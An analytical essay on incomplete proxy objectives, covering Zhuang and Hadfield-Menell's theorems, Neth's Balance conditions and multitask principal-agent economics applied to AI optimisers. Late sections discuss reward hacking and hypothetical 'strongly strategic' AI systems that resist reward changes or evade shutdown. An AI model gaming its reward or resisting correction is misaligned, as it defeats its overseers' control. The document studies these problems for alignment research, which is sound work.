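In the happiness and beauty example, the sensitivity of happiness is 1/(2ˣ ln 2) and that of beauty is 1/(2ʸ ln 2). At the best feasible state, both are about 0.14, so the principal would gain nothing by moving a little of the resource from one to the other. After the agent maximises happiness with beauty's floor at 0, the sensitivity of happiness is about 0.08 and that of beauty is 1.44. A unit of resource would then do 19 times as much good if the agent spent it on beauty rather than happiness.

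Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell informally describe sensitivity as how much the human cares about an attribute in the current state, which is slightly misleading because sensitivity also depends on the resources needed to increase the attribute. In this example, a point of happiness and a point of beauty always add the same amount to true utility. Their sensitivities differ only because increasing happiness now takes so many more resources. The paper also uses sensitivity in its remedies that revise the proxy over time.

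Proposition 1 gives three requirements that are together sufficient for the compactness condition:

1. The sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute increases, and it tends to 0 as the attribute grows without limit.
2. U and C are both *additively separable*, which means that each is a sum of terms and each term depends on only one attribute.
3. An extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed positive amount of the resource, however low the attribute already is.

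The linear example does not meet the sensitivity requirement. The sensitivity of x is always 1 and that of y is always 2, so moving resources from x to y always produces a gain.

The utility function U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ with the constraint x + y ≤ 6 meets all three requirements. Each unit of x or y uses one unit of the limit, but adds less utility the more of that attribute there already is. The best feasible state has 3 of each and a utility of −0.25. If the principal rewards x alone, true utility ends at about −1.02 when y has a floor of 0, at −32 when the floor is −5, and at −1,024 when it is −10. Lowering the floor by one unit roughly doubles the loss, whereas it added only about one unit to the loss in the example of happiness and beauty.

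The happiness and beauty example satisfies the compactness condition but not the requirement on resource use, since lowering beauty frees less and less of the resource. The three requirements are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Still, we cannot simply drop the one on resource use. If the constraint is still 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 but true utility is √(2ˣ) + √(2ʸ), the other two requirements hold. However, utility can never fall below 0, so at u = 0 every state that satisfies the constraint is acceptable, and no box contains them all.

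One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reviewers called additive separability "an incredibly strong assumption" and wanted them to write out the formulas instead of hiding the assumption behind the term. Additive separability excludes every case in which the value or cost of one attribute depends on another. For example, a varied feed may be worth little to users if the posts are bad. Diversity and engagement quality would then interact, and true utility would not be a sum of separate terms. Theorem 2 does not require separability, so the compactness condition could still hold in such a case, but the principal would have to establish it another way.

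### The proof of Proposition 1 and how to complete it

The published proof starts from a feasible state and moves away from it along a straight line. If no attribute falls along the line, the state eventually breaks the resource constraint. Otherwise, some attributes fall while others may rise. The sensitivity of a rising attribute tends to 0, while that of a falling attribute never drops below its starting value. Beyond some point, taking a unit of resource from the falling attributes therefore lowers utility by more than adding it to the rising ones can raise it. The requirement on resource use ensures that the resource freed by the falling attributes keeps growing at a steady rate or faster, so utility falls without limit.

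This shows that every straight line eventually leaves the acceptable states, but a set can have that property and still be unbounded. For example, the points (a, b) where b is within 1 of a² form a strip along a parabola. Every straight line that starts in the strip leaves it, but the strip goes on forever, and an agent that can follow a curve could stay inside it. Informal accounts of compactness have the same weakness, because they only rule out going too far in a fixed direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say compactness means that a large enough change in any direction is infeasible or undesirable, and Neth gives a similar description.

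We can close the gap by measuring each attribute by the amount of resource it uses, a step that is also our own working. Under additive separability, C is a sum of terms cᵢ(sᵢ), one for each attribute. Let rᵢ = cᵢ(sᵢ). We then describe each state by its rᵢ values instead of its sᵢ values. By the requirement on resource use, cᵢ rises at no less than a fixed positive rate, so each value of sᵢ matches exactly one value of rᵢ, and rᵢ can be any real number. A set of states is bounded in the new units exactly when it is bounded in the old ones.

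The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. In the new units, the constraint limits the plain sum of the rᵢ, so the region it allows has a flat boundary and is convex. (A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it.)
2. By the chain rule, the rate at which utility rises with rᵢ is the sensitivity of attribute i. This never increases as rᵢ rises, so each attribute has constant or diminishing returns, and true utility is a concave function of the rᵢ.
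3. The states at which a concave function is at least u form a convex set. The acceptable states are the overlap of this set with the region in step 1, so they are convex as well. They are also closed, because U and C are continuous.
4. An unbounded set that is closed and convex must contain a straight half-line. By the straight-line argument, which works in the new units just as it did in the old ones, the acceptable states contain no half-line. They are therefore bounded.

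Proposition 1 is therefore correct as stated. The set of acceptable states is always convex in the new units, and the strip along the parabola is not convex, so it is not a counterexample.

Proposition 1 covers only "nonlinear warps" of a simpler case with linear utility. The same reviewer wondered whether this was true of the results for separable functions, but guessed that it was not quite true. The change of units measures each attribute by its contribution to utility instead of by its resource use, so true utility becomes a plain sum, and each further unit of an attribute takes at least as many resources as the last. Every world that meets the three requirements is therefore a relabelled version of one with linear utility and a convex constraint, which is how the reviewer had wanted the paper to present its model.

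## Does the theorem's condition identify the proxies that do harm?

Neth argues that the compactness condition does not reliably identify the proxies that do harm. The condition can hold where optimising the proxy benefits the principal, and it fails for a large class of utility functions under which proxies can still do harm. He proposes two other conditions in its place.

### When the floor protects the principal

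Neth's first objection uses the happiness and beauty example (true utility x + y, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20), which satisfies the compactness condition. Neither happiness nor beauty can fall below 0. Suppose the principal starts with 2 of each, for a true utility of 4, and rewards happiness alone. The agent raises happiness to about 4.25 and cuts beauty to 0, which leaves the principal slightly better off. Beauty cannot fall far enough to outweigh the gain in happiness. Neth concludes that the condition is too weak to explain why proxies fail.

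A high floor can even make optimising an incomplete proxy lead to the best feasible state. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility is x + 2y, again with floors at 0. The compactness condition also holds here, but x uses so much of the resource that the best feasible state has x at 0 and y at about 3.58, for a true utility of 7.17. An agent rewarded only for y reaches that same state. If x could fall to −5, optimising the same proxy would give a true utility of 3.61, about half of what the best state would then offer.

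This is consistent with Theorem 2, which guarantees a loss only when the floor is low enough. For a principal who starts at (2, 2), the guarantee requires a floor of beauty below about −0.26, so a floor of 0 is too high. With a floor of −1, utility would end at 3.29, below where it started. *Avoiding the Midas Touch*, the supplement of June 2020, calls compactness "the key criterion" in the theorem, whereas the published paper lists a sufficiently low floor as a second criterion. So Neth is right that compactness alone is a poor warning sign. A principal also has to estimate how far the omitted attributes can fall, which is hard for something like community well-being.

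### When there is a limit to how bad things can get

The second objection is that the condition excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If true utility can never fall below some number m, every state that satisfies the resource constraint is acceptable at level m, and no box contains them all. Neth finds this implausible, since a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things get. He adds that unbounded utility functions also cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

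His example passes the sum of happiness and beauty through a sigmoid function:

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

This turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the order of the states. The best feasible state still has 3.32 of each attribute, and an agent rewarded for happiness still ends with no beauty, but the compactness condition now fails.

This damages Theorem 2 less than it seems, by an argument of our own. The proof that a low floor guarantees a loss takes one level u at a time, and it needs the acceptable states to be compact only at that level. For any u between 0 and 1, σ(x + y) is at least u exactly when x + y is at least ln(u / (1 − u)). The states acceptable at level u are therefore the ones acceptable at level ln(u / (1 − u)) of the plain sum, which form a compact set. The proof therefore works at every level above 0.

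| Level u of the sigmoid utility | Equivalent level of x + y | Threshold floor of beauty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −2.11 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −4.32 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −8.92 |

The proof breaks down only at levels of 0 and below, which the sigmoid utility doesn't reach on any path. The condition could therefore be amended slightly to require compactness only at levels above the greatest lower bound of true utility. This is the same as the original condition if utility has no lower bound. If it has one, a low enough floor takes utility as close to that bound as we like.

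Some bounded functions also fail the amended condition, and the same argument limits the damage for them. One is the earlier example, √(2ˣ) + √(2ʸ), where the acceptable states are compact only at levels above √20, or about 4.47. A principal who starts at (3, 3) has a utility of 5.66, so a low enough floor guarantees that they end up worse off, but no floor can take their utility below 4.47. Neth's objection therefore holds against the claim that an incomplete proxy can push utility below any level, which makes sense only if there is no worst level. The more modest claim, that the principal ends up worse off than they began, is largely unaffected.

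Cross and colleagues avoid this difficulty through their definitions. In their model, the level η can be anything from the lowest value that humans assign to a state up to, but not including, the highest. Their results apply only to bounded value functions.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

By Theorem 1, the omitted attributes end at their floors whenever the agent's path converges. Neth therefore looks for the simplest extra assumption that would make this outcome bad.

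*Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor. If it holds, Theorem 1 implies that the agent does not end in any of these best states. Neth supports the assumption by comparing the attributes to parties who bargain over a fixed resource. A good settlement would very likely give something to at least one of the parties that the proxy leaves out.

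This comparison has limits, because a principal who simply adds up the attributes may well put no resources into one that takes a lot of them to increase, as in the example with 2ˣ⁺³. How plausible the assumption is also depends on the proxy. It is plausible for a department that rewards only the paper count, but much less so for one that rewards everything except neat formatting.

When the proxy rewards a single attribute and the path converges, the proxy does harm exactly when Minimal Balance holds. If Minimal Balance fails, some best state has every omitted attribute at its floor and as much of the rewarded attribute as the resource allows, and the agent ends there. With two or more rewarded attributes, failure of Minimal Balance doesn't guarantee that the proxy is harmless, because the proxy may still weight those attributes wrongly.

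A principal may care more about losing what they already have than about missing the ideal. Under *Actual Balance*, the comparison is with the starting state. The condition holds if some unmentioned attribute starts above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Given Theorem 1, full optimisation then leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing would have.

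Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but the reverse is not true. In the happiness and beauty example, the best feasible state without beauty has a utility of 4.25. Minimal Balance holds because the ideal state contains beauty. Actual Balance also holds for a principal who starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but fails for one at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also require less of the principal's utility function than compactness does. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not affect compactness, but other changes that keep the order of the states can, as the sigmoid shows. Actual Balance requires only an order, which may leave some pairs of states unranked. Minimal Balance requires only that some states be the best. Neth counts this in favour of both conditions, since people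 who doubt that value comes in measurable amounts can still accept them.

The amended compactness condition closes most of this gap. A continuous, order-preserving relabelling changes the numbers attached to the acceptable sets but not the sets themselves, so compact sets stay compact. A principal who can rank all states, but cannot say how much better one is than another, can therefore still use the amended condition.

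### Does Actual Balance assume its conclusion?

In the two-attribute example, it nearly does. The agent ends in the best feasible state with no beauty, which is the one where happiness is at its maximum. Actual Balance here means that this final state is worse than the start. Theorem 1 shows which state the agent reaches, but the conclusion that this state is bad comes from the assumption.

With more attributes, Actual Balance can require more than the conclusion does. The recommendation system with four attributes started at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a true utility of 16, and its designers rewarded only ad revenue and engagement quality. A feasible state with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else has a utility of 17.32, which beats the start, and so does the equivalent state with no well-being. Actual Balance therefore fails, yet full optimisation reduces true utility to 14.14. The condition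 doesn't cover this harm because it applies to the omitted attributes one at a time, whereas the agent sends them all to their floors together. It would be enough to assume that the start is better than every feasible state with *all* the omitted attributes at their floors. That assumption holds here, but it is even closer to the conclusion.

Actual Balance can still be useful, because a principal can judge it without knowing the agent's path or the weights in the proxy. For example, the head of a department can ask whether any number of papers would make up for a complete loss of originality. But to answer, the head needs to know how many papers the staff could write if they stopped caring about originality altogether, and people have little experience of such extremes.

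Neth also appeals to Chesterton's Fence, the parable about not removing a fence until you know why someone put it there. On this view, the world may be far from ideal, but it is the way it is for some reason. This argument is more persuasive for a long-established institution than for a principal who has barely begun. The start at (2, 2), for example, uses only 8 of the 20 units of the resource, so the agent can gain a lot before it has to give up any beauty.

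Compactness can supply the independent support that Actual Balance lacks. If u is the utility of the starting state and the floor of an omitted attribute is below the threshold for u, then no feasible state with that attribute at its floor can match the starting utility, which is what Actual Balance requires. At (3, 3) the threshold floor of beauty is 2 and the actual floor is 0, so Actual Balance follows. The premises of Theorem 2 are therefore one way to establish Neth's condition, and they rest on reasons, such as diminishing returns, that make no reference to where the agent will end up. We derived this link ourselves, but it suggests that the two accounts are better used together than treated as rivals.

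### Measuring the loss

Neth defines two measures of how much utility the principal loses when a proxy is maximised. *Ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. The figures below are for the happiness and beauty example, with floors at 0 and a reward for happiness alone.

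| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility at the start | 6 | 4 |
| Utility of the best feasible state | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Utility after full optimisation | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |

Minimal Balance makes the first measure positive, and Actual Balance makes the second positive. The principal at (2, 2) has a negative actual loss, which is a gain, so they should prefer the proxy to doing nothing, even though it leaves them 2.40 short of the ideal.

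The ideal loss is also the most utility that a principal should give up to replace the proxy with true utility. Suppose measuring beauty and working out how much it matters would use up 3 units of utility. Optimising true utility would then yield a net 3.64, less than the proxy's 4.25. The principal at (2, 2) should therefore use the proxy, while the principal at (3, 3) should reject both options and keep what they have. If the work used up only 1 unit, optimising true utility would yield a net 5.64. That would make it the best choice at (2, 2), but the principal at (3, 3) should still keep what they have.

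These comparisons require cardinal utility (amounts, not just a ranking), as Neth acknowledges, so they assume more than the two Balance conditions do. Under the sigmoid, the same states in the same order give an ideal loss of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether that loss is small depends on what else worth 0.013 the principal could have gained, and we can't determine that from a ranking alone.

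### The charge that the theorems restate their assumptions

Neth accepts the basic model and disputes one condition. Some of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's NeurIPS reviewers doubted that the results had much content at all. One reviewer put each theorem into plain prose to show how simple it was, paraphrasing Theorem 1 as the claim that if moving in one direction always makes more utility available in the others, an optimal agent will move that way as far as possible. The reviewer was torn over whether the simplicity of the intuitions behind the results was a strength or a weakness, and thought the setting too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning problem.

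A second reviewer called it "obvious" that a user could lose a lot under an objective that covers only some attributes, since examples are easy to create. The reviewer added that research on adversarial inputs had already shown large losses from much smaller differences.

The charge of obviousness does not quite fit Theorem 2, because the theorem covers every incomplete proxy and every path that maximises it, while examples can show only that some proxies do harm. The first reviewer's complaint is fairer, especially for Theorem 1, whose short proof does little more than apply the assumption that every attribute uses up the resource.

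A third reviewer was glad to see a formal version of an argument that Russell and others had made only in words. The meta-reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper hoped that papers of this kind would "pave the way to future discussion". To some extent this has happened, because stating a simple intuition formally made it possible to find out where it fails. Neth objects to the theorem that the floor might be too high or the utility function bounded. Nobody could have made these objections to Russell's remark about extreme values, which mentions no floor and no level of utility.

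### Attributes that help each other

The reviewers criticised the assumptions that true utility and the constraint function strictly increase with every attribute. The proof that a low floor guarantees a loss uses the assumptions that the constraint function and the proxy increase. It doesn't use the assumption that true utility increases, because continuity and compactness are enough.

The warning therefore extends to principals who value attributes only in combination. Suppose true utility is the lower of happiness and beauty. More of the higher one then adds nothing, which breaks the assumption about U. But for true utility to be at least u, both attributes must lie between u and 4.32, so the set of acceptable states is still compact. If the principal starts at (3, 3) and rewards happiness, with beauty's floor at 0, true utility falls from 3 to 0, a greater proportional loss than when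 the attributes are added together.

The assumption about the constraint is the one that matters. It rules out cases where raising one attribute makes room for more of another even once the resource has run out. If the principal starts with idle resources, as the department did with its spare hours, all the attributes can still rise together until those resources are used up.

The platform whose users leave when well-being drops is one such world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that community well-being y ranges from 0 to 10 and ad revenue can be at most 0.4y(10 − y). Revenue is low when well-being is high because the platform keeps its users content by showing them few ads. True utility is the sum of revenue and well-being.

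An agent rewarded only for revenue stops at a well-being of 5, where revenue reaches its maximum of 10 and true utility is 15. The best feasible state has a well-being of 6.25 and a true utility of 15.63. The omission therefore leaves the principal slightly worse off, but well-being stays far above its floor, and lowering the floor would change nothing. Neither theorem applies to this case. Well-being would lose this protection if the agent found another way to keep users on the platform, such as making it harder for them to leave.

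Cross and colleagues can represent such cases because they do not use a constraint function. They define each attribute as a measurement on states of the world, and the feasible combinations are those that some state produces. They then consider the Pareto frontier, the feasible combinations from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. On the platform, well-being ranges from 5 to 10 along this frontier, and the agent ends at 5.

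### How the world is divided into attributes

Both the constraint and whether a proxy counts as incomplete depend on which quantities the modeller treats as attributes. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of Cross and colleagues' work, notes that there can be many ways to split a single value function into attributes. The attributes might be abstract, like happiness, or each might stand for everything that one person values.

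Changing the units of an attribute does not affect the theorems, provided the new scale keeps the order and still covers all the real numbers, but mixing attributes together can matter a great deal. Another variation on the happiness and beauty example shows this. Suppose people enjoy beautiful surroundings, so that a survey of enjoyment measures happiness plus half of beauty, or x + y/2. True utility is then the sum of two new attributes, the survey score and the remaining y/2, and a principal who rewards only the survey score has omitted the second.

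Theorem 1 does not apply to this division because the resource needed no longer increases with each attribute. If it did apply, the agent would reduce the omitted half of beauty's value to its floor. To lower that attribute while keeping the survey score constant, the agent would have to replace beauty with happiness, and beyond a certain point that takes more of the resource. The agent ends with 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a true utility of 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64.

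Under the original division, this proxy is complete but gives beauty too little weight, while under the new one it is incomplete. Both descriptions are correct, and the agent behaves the same way under either. So a principal cannot tell how dangerous a proxy is by counting the attributes it omits. They have to find a division in which every attribute draws on the shared resource, and then check which of those attributes the proxy omits.

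One alternative is to measure incompleteness without listing attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) counts the bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward function. In that model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. Like Actual Balance, the model uses the present as a benchmark, comparing the agent's results with the performance already achieved.

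### How soon the harm comes

Like the two theorems, the Balance conditions do not determine when the harm will occur. If Actual Balance holds, true utility may fall as soon as optimisation begins or only after a long period of gains.

The difference can be large even between two agents with the same start and the same proxy. Suppose both begin at (3, 3) and are rewarded for happiness. An agent that wastes nothing first uses idle resources to raise happiness to 3.58. It then trades beauty for happiness, and true utility does not fall below 6 until happiness passes 4, which is 94 per cent of its maximum. A careless agent might start by cutting beauty to 1 while raising happiness by only 0.01, which would reduce true utility to 4.01.

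## How does an optimising machine differ from an employee paid for measurable work?

An employee paid for measurable work also neglects whatever the measure omits. But effort is a burden to the employee, so a weaker incentive produces a weaker response. An agent that simply maximises its proxy has no such burden, so shrinking its reward does not change what it does. The economics of incentives therefore explains the neglect well, but one of its main remedies, weak incentives, does not work on such an agent unless something else restrains it.

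### Effort on two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to teach the basic skills that standardised tests cover. The opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better.

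In a two-task version of the model, the teacher chooses effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on higher-order thinking. These efforts cost the teacher C(t₁, t₂) and benefit the school by B(t₁, t₂). Tests give a noisy reading of t₁ and no information about t₂. The teacher receives a fixed salary plus a bonus of α per point of the reading. The best α maximises the joint surplus, which is the school's benefit minus the teacher's costs of effort and risk. The salary only divides this surplus between them.

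The teacher raises t₁ until the last unit of effort costs α, and t₂ until the last unit costs nothing. If work on one task makes the other more tiring, each extra unit of t₁ lowers t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, where subscripts stand for derivatives. The best bonus takes this loss into account:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The numerator is the value of another unit of t₁ minus the value of the t₂ it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the test is noisy (σ²) and the teacher dislikes risk (r).

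Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher without a bonus puts 1 unit of effort into each task. If u and v are the changes from that level, the extra cost is (u² + v² + uv)/2. There is no noise, and a unit of basic skills is worth 1 to the school.

| Bonus | Effort on basic skills | Effort on higher-order thinking | Surplus if higher-order thinking is worth 1 per unit | Surplus if it is worth 2 |
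|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the two skills are equally valuable, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what a unit of basic skills is worth. If higher-order thinking is worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If it is worth three times as much, the formula gives −0.5, a penalty for good scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that teachers who can lower scores without any loss to themselves would do so to avoid the penalty, so zero can be the best bonus in that case too.

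The conclusion reverses if teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach. C₁₂ is then negative, and the best bonus rises.

These results depend on the effort people make without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers may enjoy their work up to a point and need incentives only to do more. A teacher who did nothing without a bonus would have no effort to withdraw from teaching higher-order thinking.

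The case for a fixed wage is strongest when workers mind only how much total effort they make, not how it is divided between tasks. One example is a contractor who remodels a home. The job is worth nothing without some courtesy and attention to detail, but the homeowner can measure only whether it finishes on time. On a fixed fee, the contractor works for as long as the work is agreeable and is happy to divide the time as the homeowner wishes. Even a small bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. The fixed fee is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

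Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers can monitor quality, often do. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any incentive clause for finishing on time.

### When the measure points in the wrong direction

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises performance measures by their distortion and risk. Feltham and Xie (1994) had studied distortion as a lack of "congruity" between the measure and the firm's value. A linear model shows how much the principal loses from distortion. An employee chooses two actions, a = (a₁, a₂), at a cost of |a|²/2. Output is f·a, the measure is g·a, and the employee earns a piece rate b on the measure. Suppose both actions are equally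 productive, so f = (1, 1), but the measure covers only the first, so g = (1, 0).

1. The employee maximises b(g·a) − |a|²/2, which gives a = bg = (b, 0).
2. The surplus, output minus the cost of effort, is b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2, or b − b²/2.
3. This is highest at b = f·g/|g|² = 1, where the surplus is 0.5.
4. If the principal could pay for output itself, the employee would choose a = f = (1, 1), for an output of 2, a cost of 1 and a surplus of 1.

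The best piece rate therefore achieves half of the possible surplus. In general, the fraction is the squared cosine of the angle between f and g, which is 45 degrees here. The piece rate determines how far the employee moves along g, but it cannot change the direction. Risk reduces the surplus further. With rσ² = 1, the best piece rate falls to 0.5 and the surplus to 0.25.

Unlike the teacher, this employee starts with no effort on either action, and effort on one doesn't make the other harder. A bonus for the first action therefore doesn't reduce effort on the second, and the missing 0.5 is a gain the principal never gets. A distorted measure makes weak incentives optimal when it also rewards something harmful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a repair shop that pays its mechanics for completed repairs and so induces them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. If needless repairs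 count fully in the measure but reduce the shop's output, for example with f = (1, −0.5) and g = (1, 1), the best piece rate is only 0.25, which yields a surplus of 0.0625 out of a possible 0.625.

### Why a smaller reward does not restrain a maximiser

Cutting the piece rate from 1 to 0.1 in the first linear example cuts the employee's effort from 1 to 0.1. A machine that maximises the same measure has no cost of effort, but its resources limit it to actions with |a|² ≤ 2. It chooses (1.41, 0), the largest a₁ it can reach, and makes the same choice if the designer multiplies its reward by 0.1.

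Multiplying a proxy by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks states, so the highest-ranked states stay the same. Both of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems therefore apply to the scaled proxy as well. Adding a constant to the reward makes no difference either. An employer can cut a bonus to almost nothing and raise the salary to match what the employee could earn elsewhere. A maximiser has no outside offer to match, and the proxy still determines everything it does, however small the multiplier.

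An optimising machine differs from a paid employee partly in degree. Zuo (2024), in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, studies employees who maximise pay minus the cost of effort, where multiplying all efforts by ρ multiplies the cost by ρᵏ. The principal's best contract then pays 1/k of the value of each task. The same assumption implies that halving every pay rate multiplies effort by 0.5 to the power 1/(k − 1). Effort falls by half if k is 2, by 29 per cent if k is 3, and by only 7 per cent if k is 11. With a very high k, effort costs almost nothing up to some level and then becomes prohibitive, much like a fixed limit on resources. An optimising machine is the limiting case, where such a cut has no effect on effort.

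Scaling the reward does matter if the agent's objective also contains a term that the designer does not scale, such as a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the system. That term plays the role of the employee's cost of effort. In systems that learn gradually, a smaller reward may also slow learning, but this only delays the result.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the multitask result to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but they struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may have to reward speed less than they could, so that the less reliable reward for cooperation has its full effect. This works because the car trades off the two rewards within one objective, so lowering the first raises the relative weight of the second. If speed were the only thing rewarded, halving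 its reward would not change how the car drives.

They add that designers should sometimes not reward an easily measured outcome at all. The equivalent for the teacher is a fixed salary, and a teacher paid that way still teaches. A maximiser whose reward is constant ranks every state equally, so it has no reason to do anything useful unless the designers give it some other objective.

### Bans, separate jobs and ownership

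Employers who cannot measure work well can ban outside activities as well as keep bonuses low. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse such bans, for example on personal phone calls at work, assuming that forbidding an activity is easier than limiting it to, say, 2 per cent of the day. They find that bans should be more extensive where rewards are weak because performance is hard to measure, and see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to this difficulty.

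Bans work on a maximiser too, since they remove options instead of changing the reward for each one. But a designer cannot write a ban to protect an attribute that nobody thought of.

Employers can also split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two identical workers, one should do the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other the easiest, and the second should have stronger incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks cannot be separated, since a worker on piece rates may always be able to trade quality for speed. The same difficulty would arise on a recommendation platform that used one system to maximise ad revenue and another to protect well-being, because both would need the same screen space.

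A third option is ownership. Contractors who own their equipment bear any loss in its value, so they have a reason to maintain it even if nobody can measure how well they do. Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for this in fast food, where franchisees pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives. The pattern fits the theory, but people who buy a franchise may also differ from people who apply for a manager's job.

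Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat giving an AI system the true human utility function as the equivalent of selling the firm to the agent. As a step in that direction, they ask whether designers should reward a photo-tagging system for broader results, such as the size of the social network or the amount of bad publicity. But a machine's reward has to be calculated from some measurement, whereas a contractor who neglects their own van ends up with a worse van even if nobody measures the damage. Rewarding broader results therefore gives the designer a broader proxy, which may still omit some of what the designer wants.

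### Renegotiation and implied terms

Contracts between people also have gaps, but people manage to work under them, partly because they can renegotiate. The employee may want compensation for accepting new terms, and the old contract is the starting point for bargaining.

Developers can replace the reward of most AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider "strongly strategic" systems, which could resist changes to their reward or evade shutdown, and so might have to be "bought out". In the department example, an agent that maximises the paper count can reach 10, but a new reward for both papers and originality would lower its count to 7.07, a loss of 2.93 under the original reward. An employee would accept money for such a loss, but the agent's reward counts only papers, so compensating it would take more papers, which the department is trying to avoid.

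They suggest that the agent might accept correction more readily if it were uncertain about its reward and treated human input as information about that reward. They describe their ideas about such systems as speculative.

The other reason is that the written terms are never the whole contract. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path. A person paid per box, under a contract that didn't cover vases, would still walk around the vase, because they might otherwise have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Courts and social norms add *implied terms*, so the employee takes account of more attributes than the contract lists.

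Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the problem of aligning AI with human values will need similar support. Rather than follow a fixed list of norms, a system would have to predict which actions a community would condemn, which can vary with the circumstances. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong even then if the patients believe it would anger the gods. The system's objective would also have to give condemned actions a lower value. Otherwise, the system could correctly predict that people would object to a broken vase and still break it.

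Norms also fail to stop a lot of gaming by people. The clerks in Kerr's insurance company overpaid claims even though they had colleagues and were subject to the courts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to state tests to improve her own rating. Norms probably protect an omitted attribute best when the damage is easy to see and everyone agrees that it is wrong, as with a broken vase. A decade of unoriginal papers may meet neither condition.

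### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI. *Reward hacking* means getting a high measured score without doing what the principal wants. Their first four axioms are that quality has N dimensions, that an evaluation captures only K of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has a fixed budget of effort. Effort has diminishing returns in every dimension. They also assume that the system behaves as if it gave each dimension the following weight:

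- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the dimension
- (1 − λ)w if it does not

Here w is the principal's weight and r is the evaluation's. The number λ, strictly between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the principal's objective, drives behaviour.

Proposition 1 states that dimensions outside the evaluation get no more effort than in the best allocation, and usually less, so the principal loses value. The department example fits this model, with quality equal to the square root of effort and a budget of 100. The table uses r = w = 1 and includes the two values of λ that Wang and Huang exclude.

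| λ | Paper count | Originality | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (excluded) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |
| 1 (excluded) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last row is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's maximiser. When λ is below 1, the agent's objective still gives some weight to originality, which has the same effect as the teacher's unpaid effort and lets weak incentives work again. With λ at 0.5, cutting r from 1 to 0.1 raises true utility from 13.42 to 14.13. Cutting r to 0 would produce the best allocation, because this agent always spends its whole budget and, without incentives, divides it exactly as the principal wants. In this model, the principal therefore has no reason to evaluate the system at all, and Wang and Huang avoid this conclusion only by requiring r to be positive.

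The paper acknowledges that the proposition's claim about effort is an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result. It also claims that distortion is inevitable under any evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality has, but the proof does not establish this. A department that rewarded the sum of paper count and originality would evaluate two dimensions with one number, and maximising that number gives the best allocation. The proof requires the evaluation to give some dimensions no weight, however many numbers it produces.

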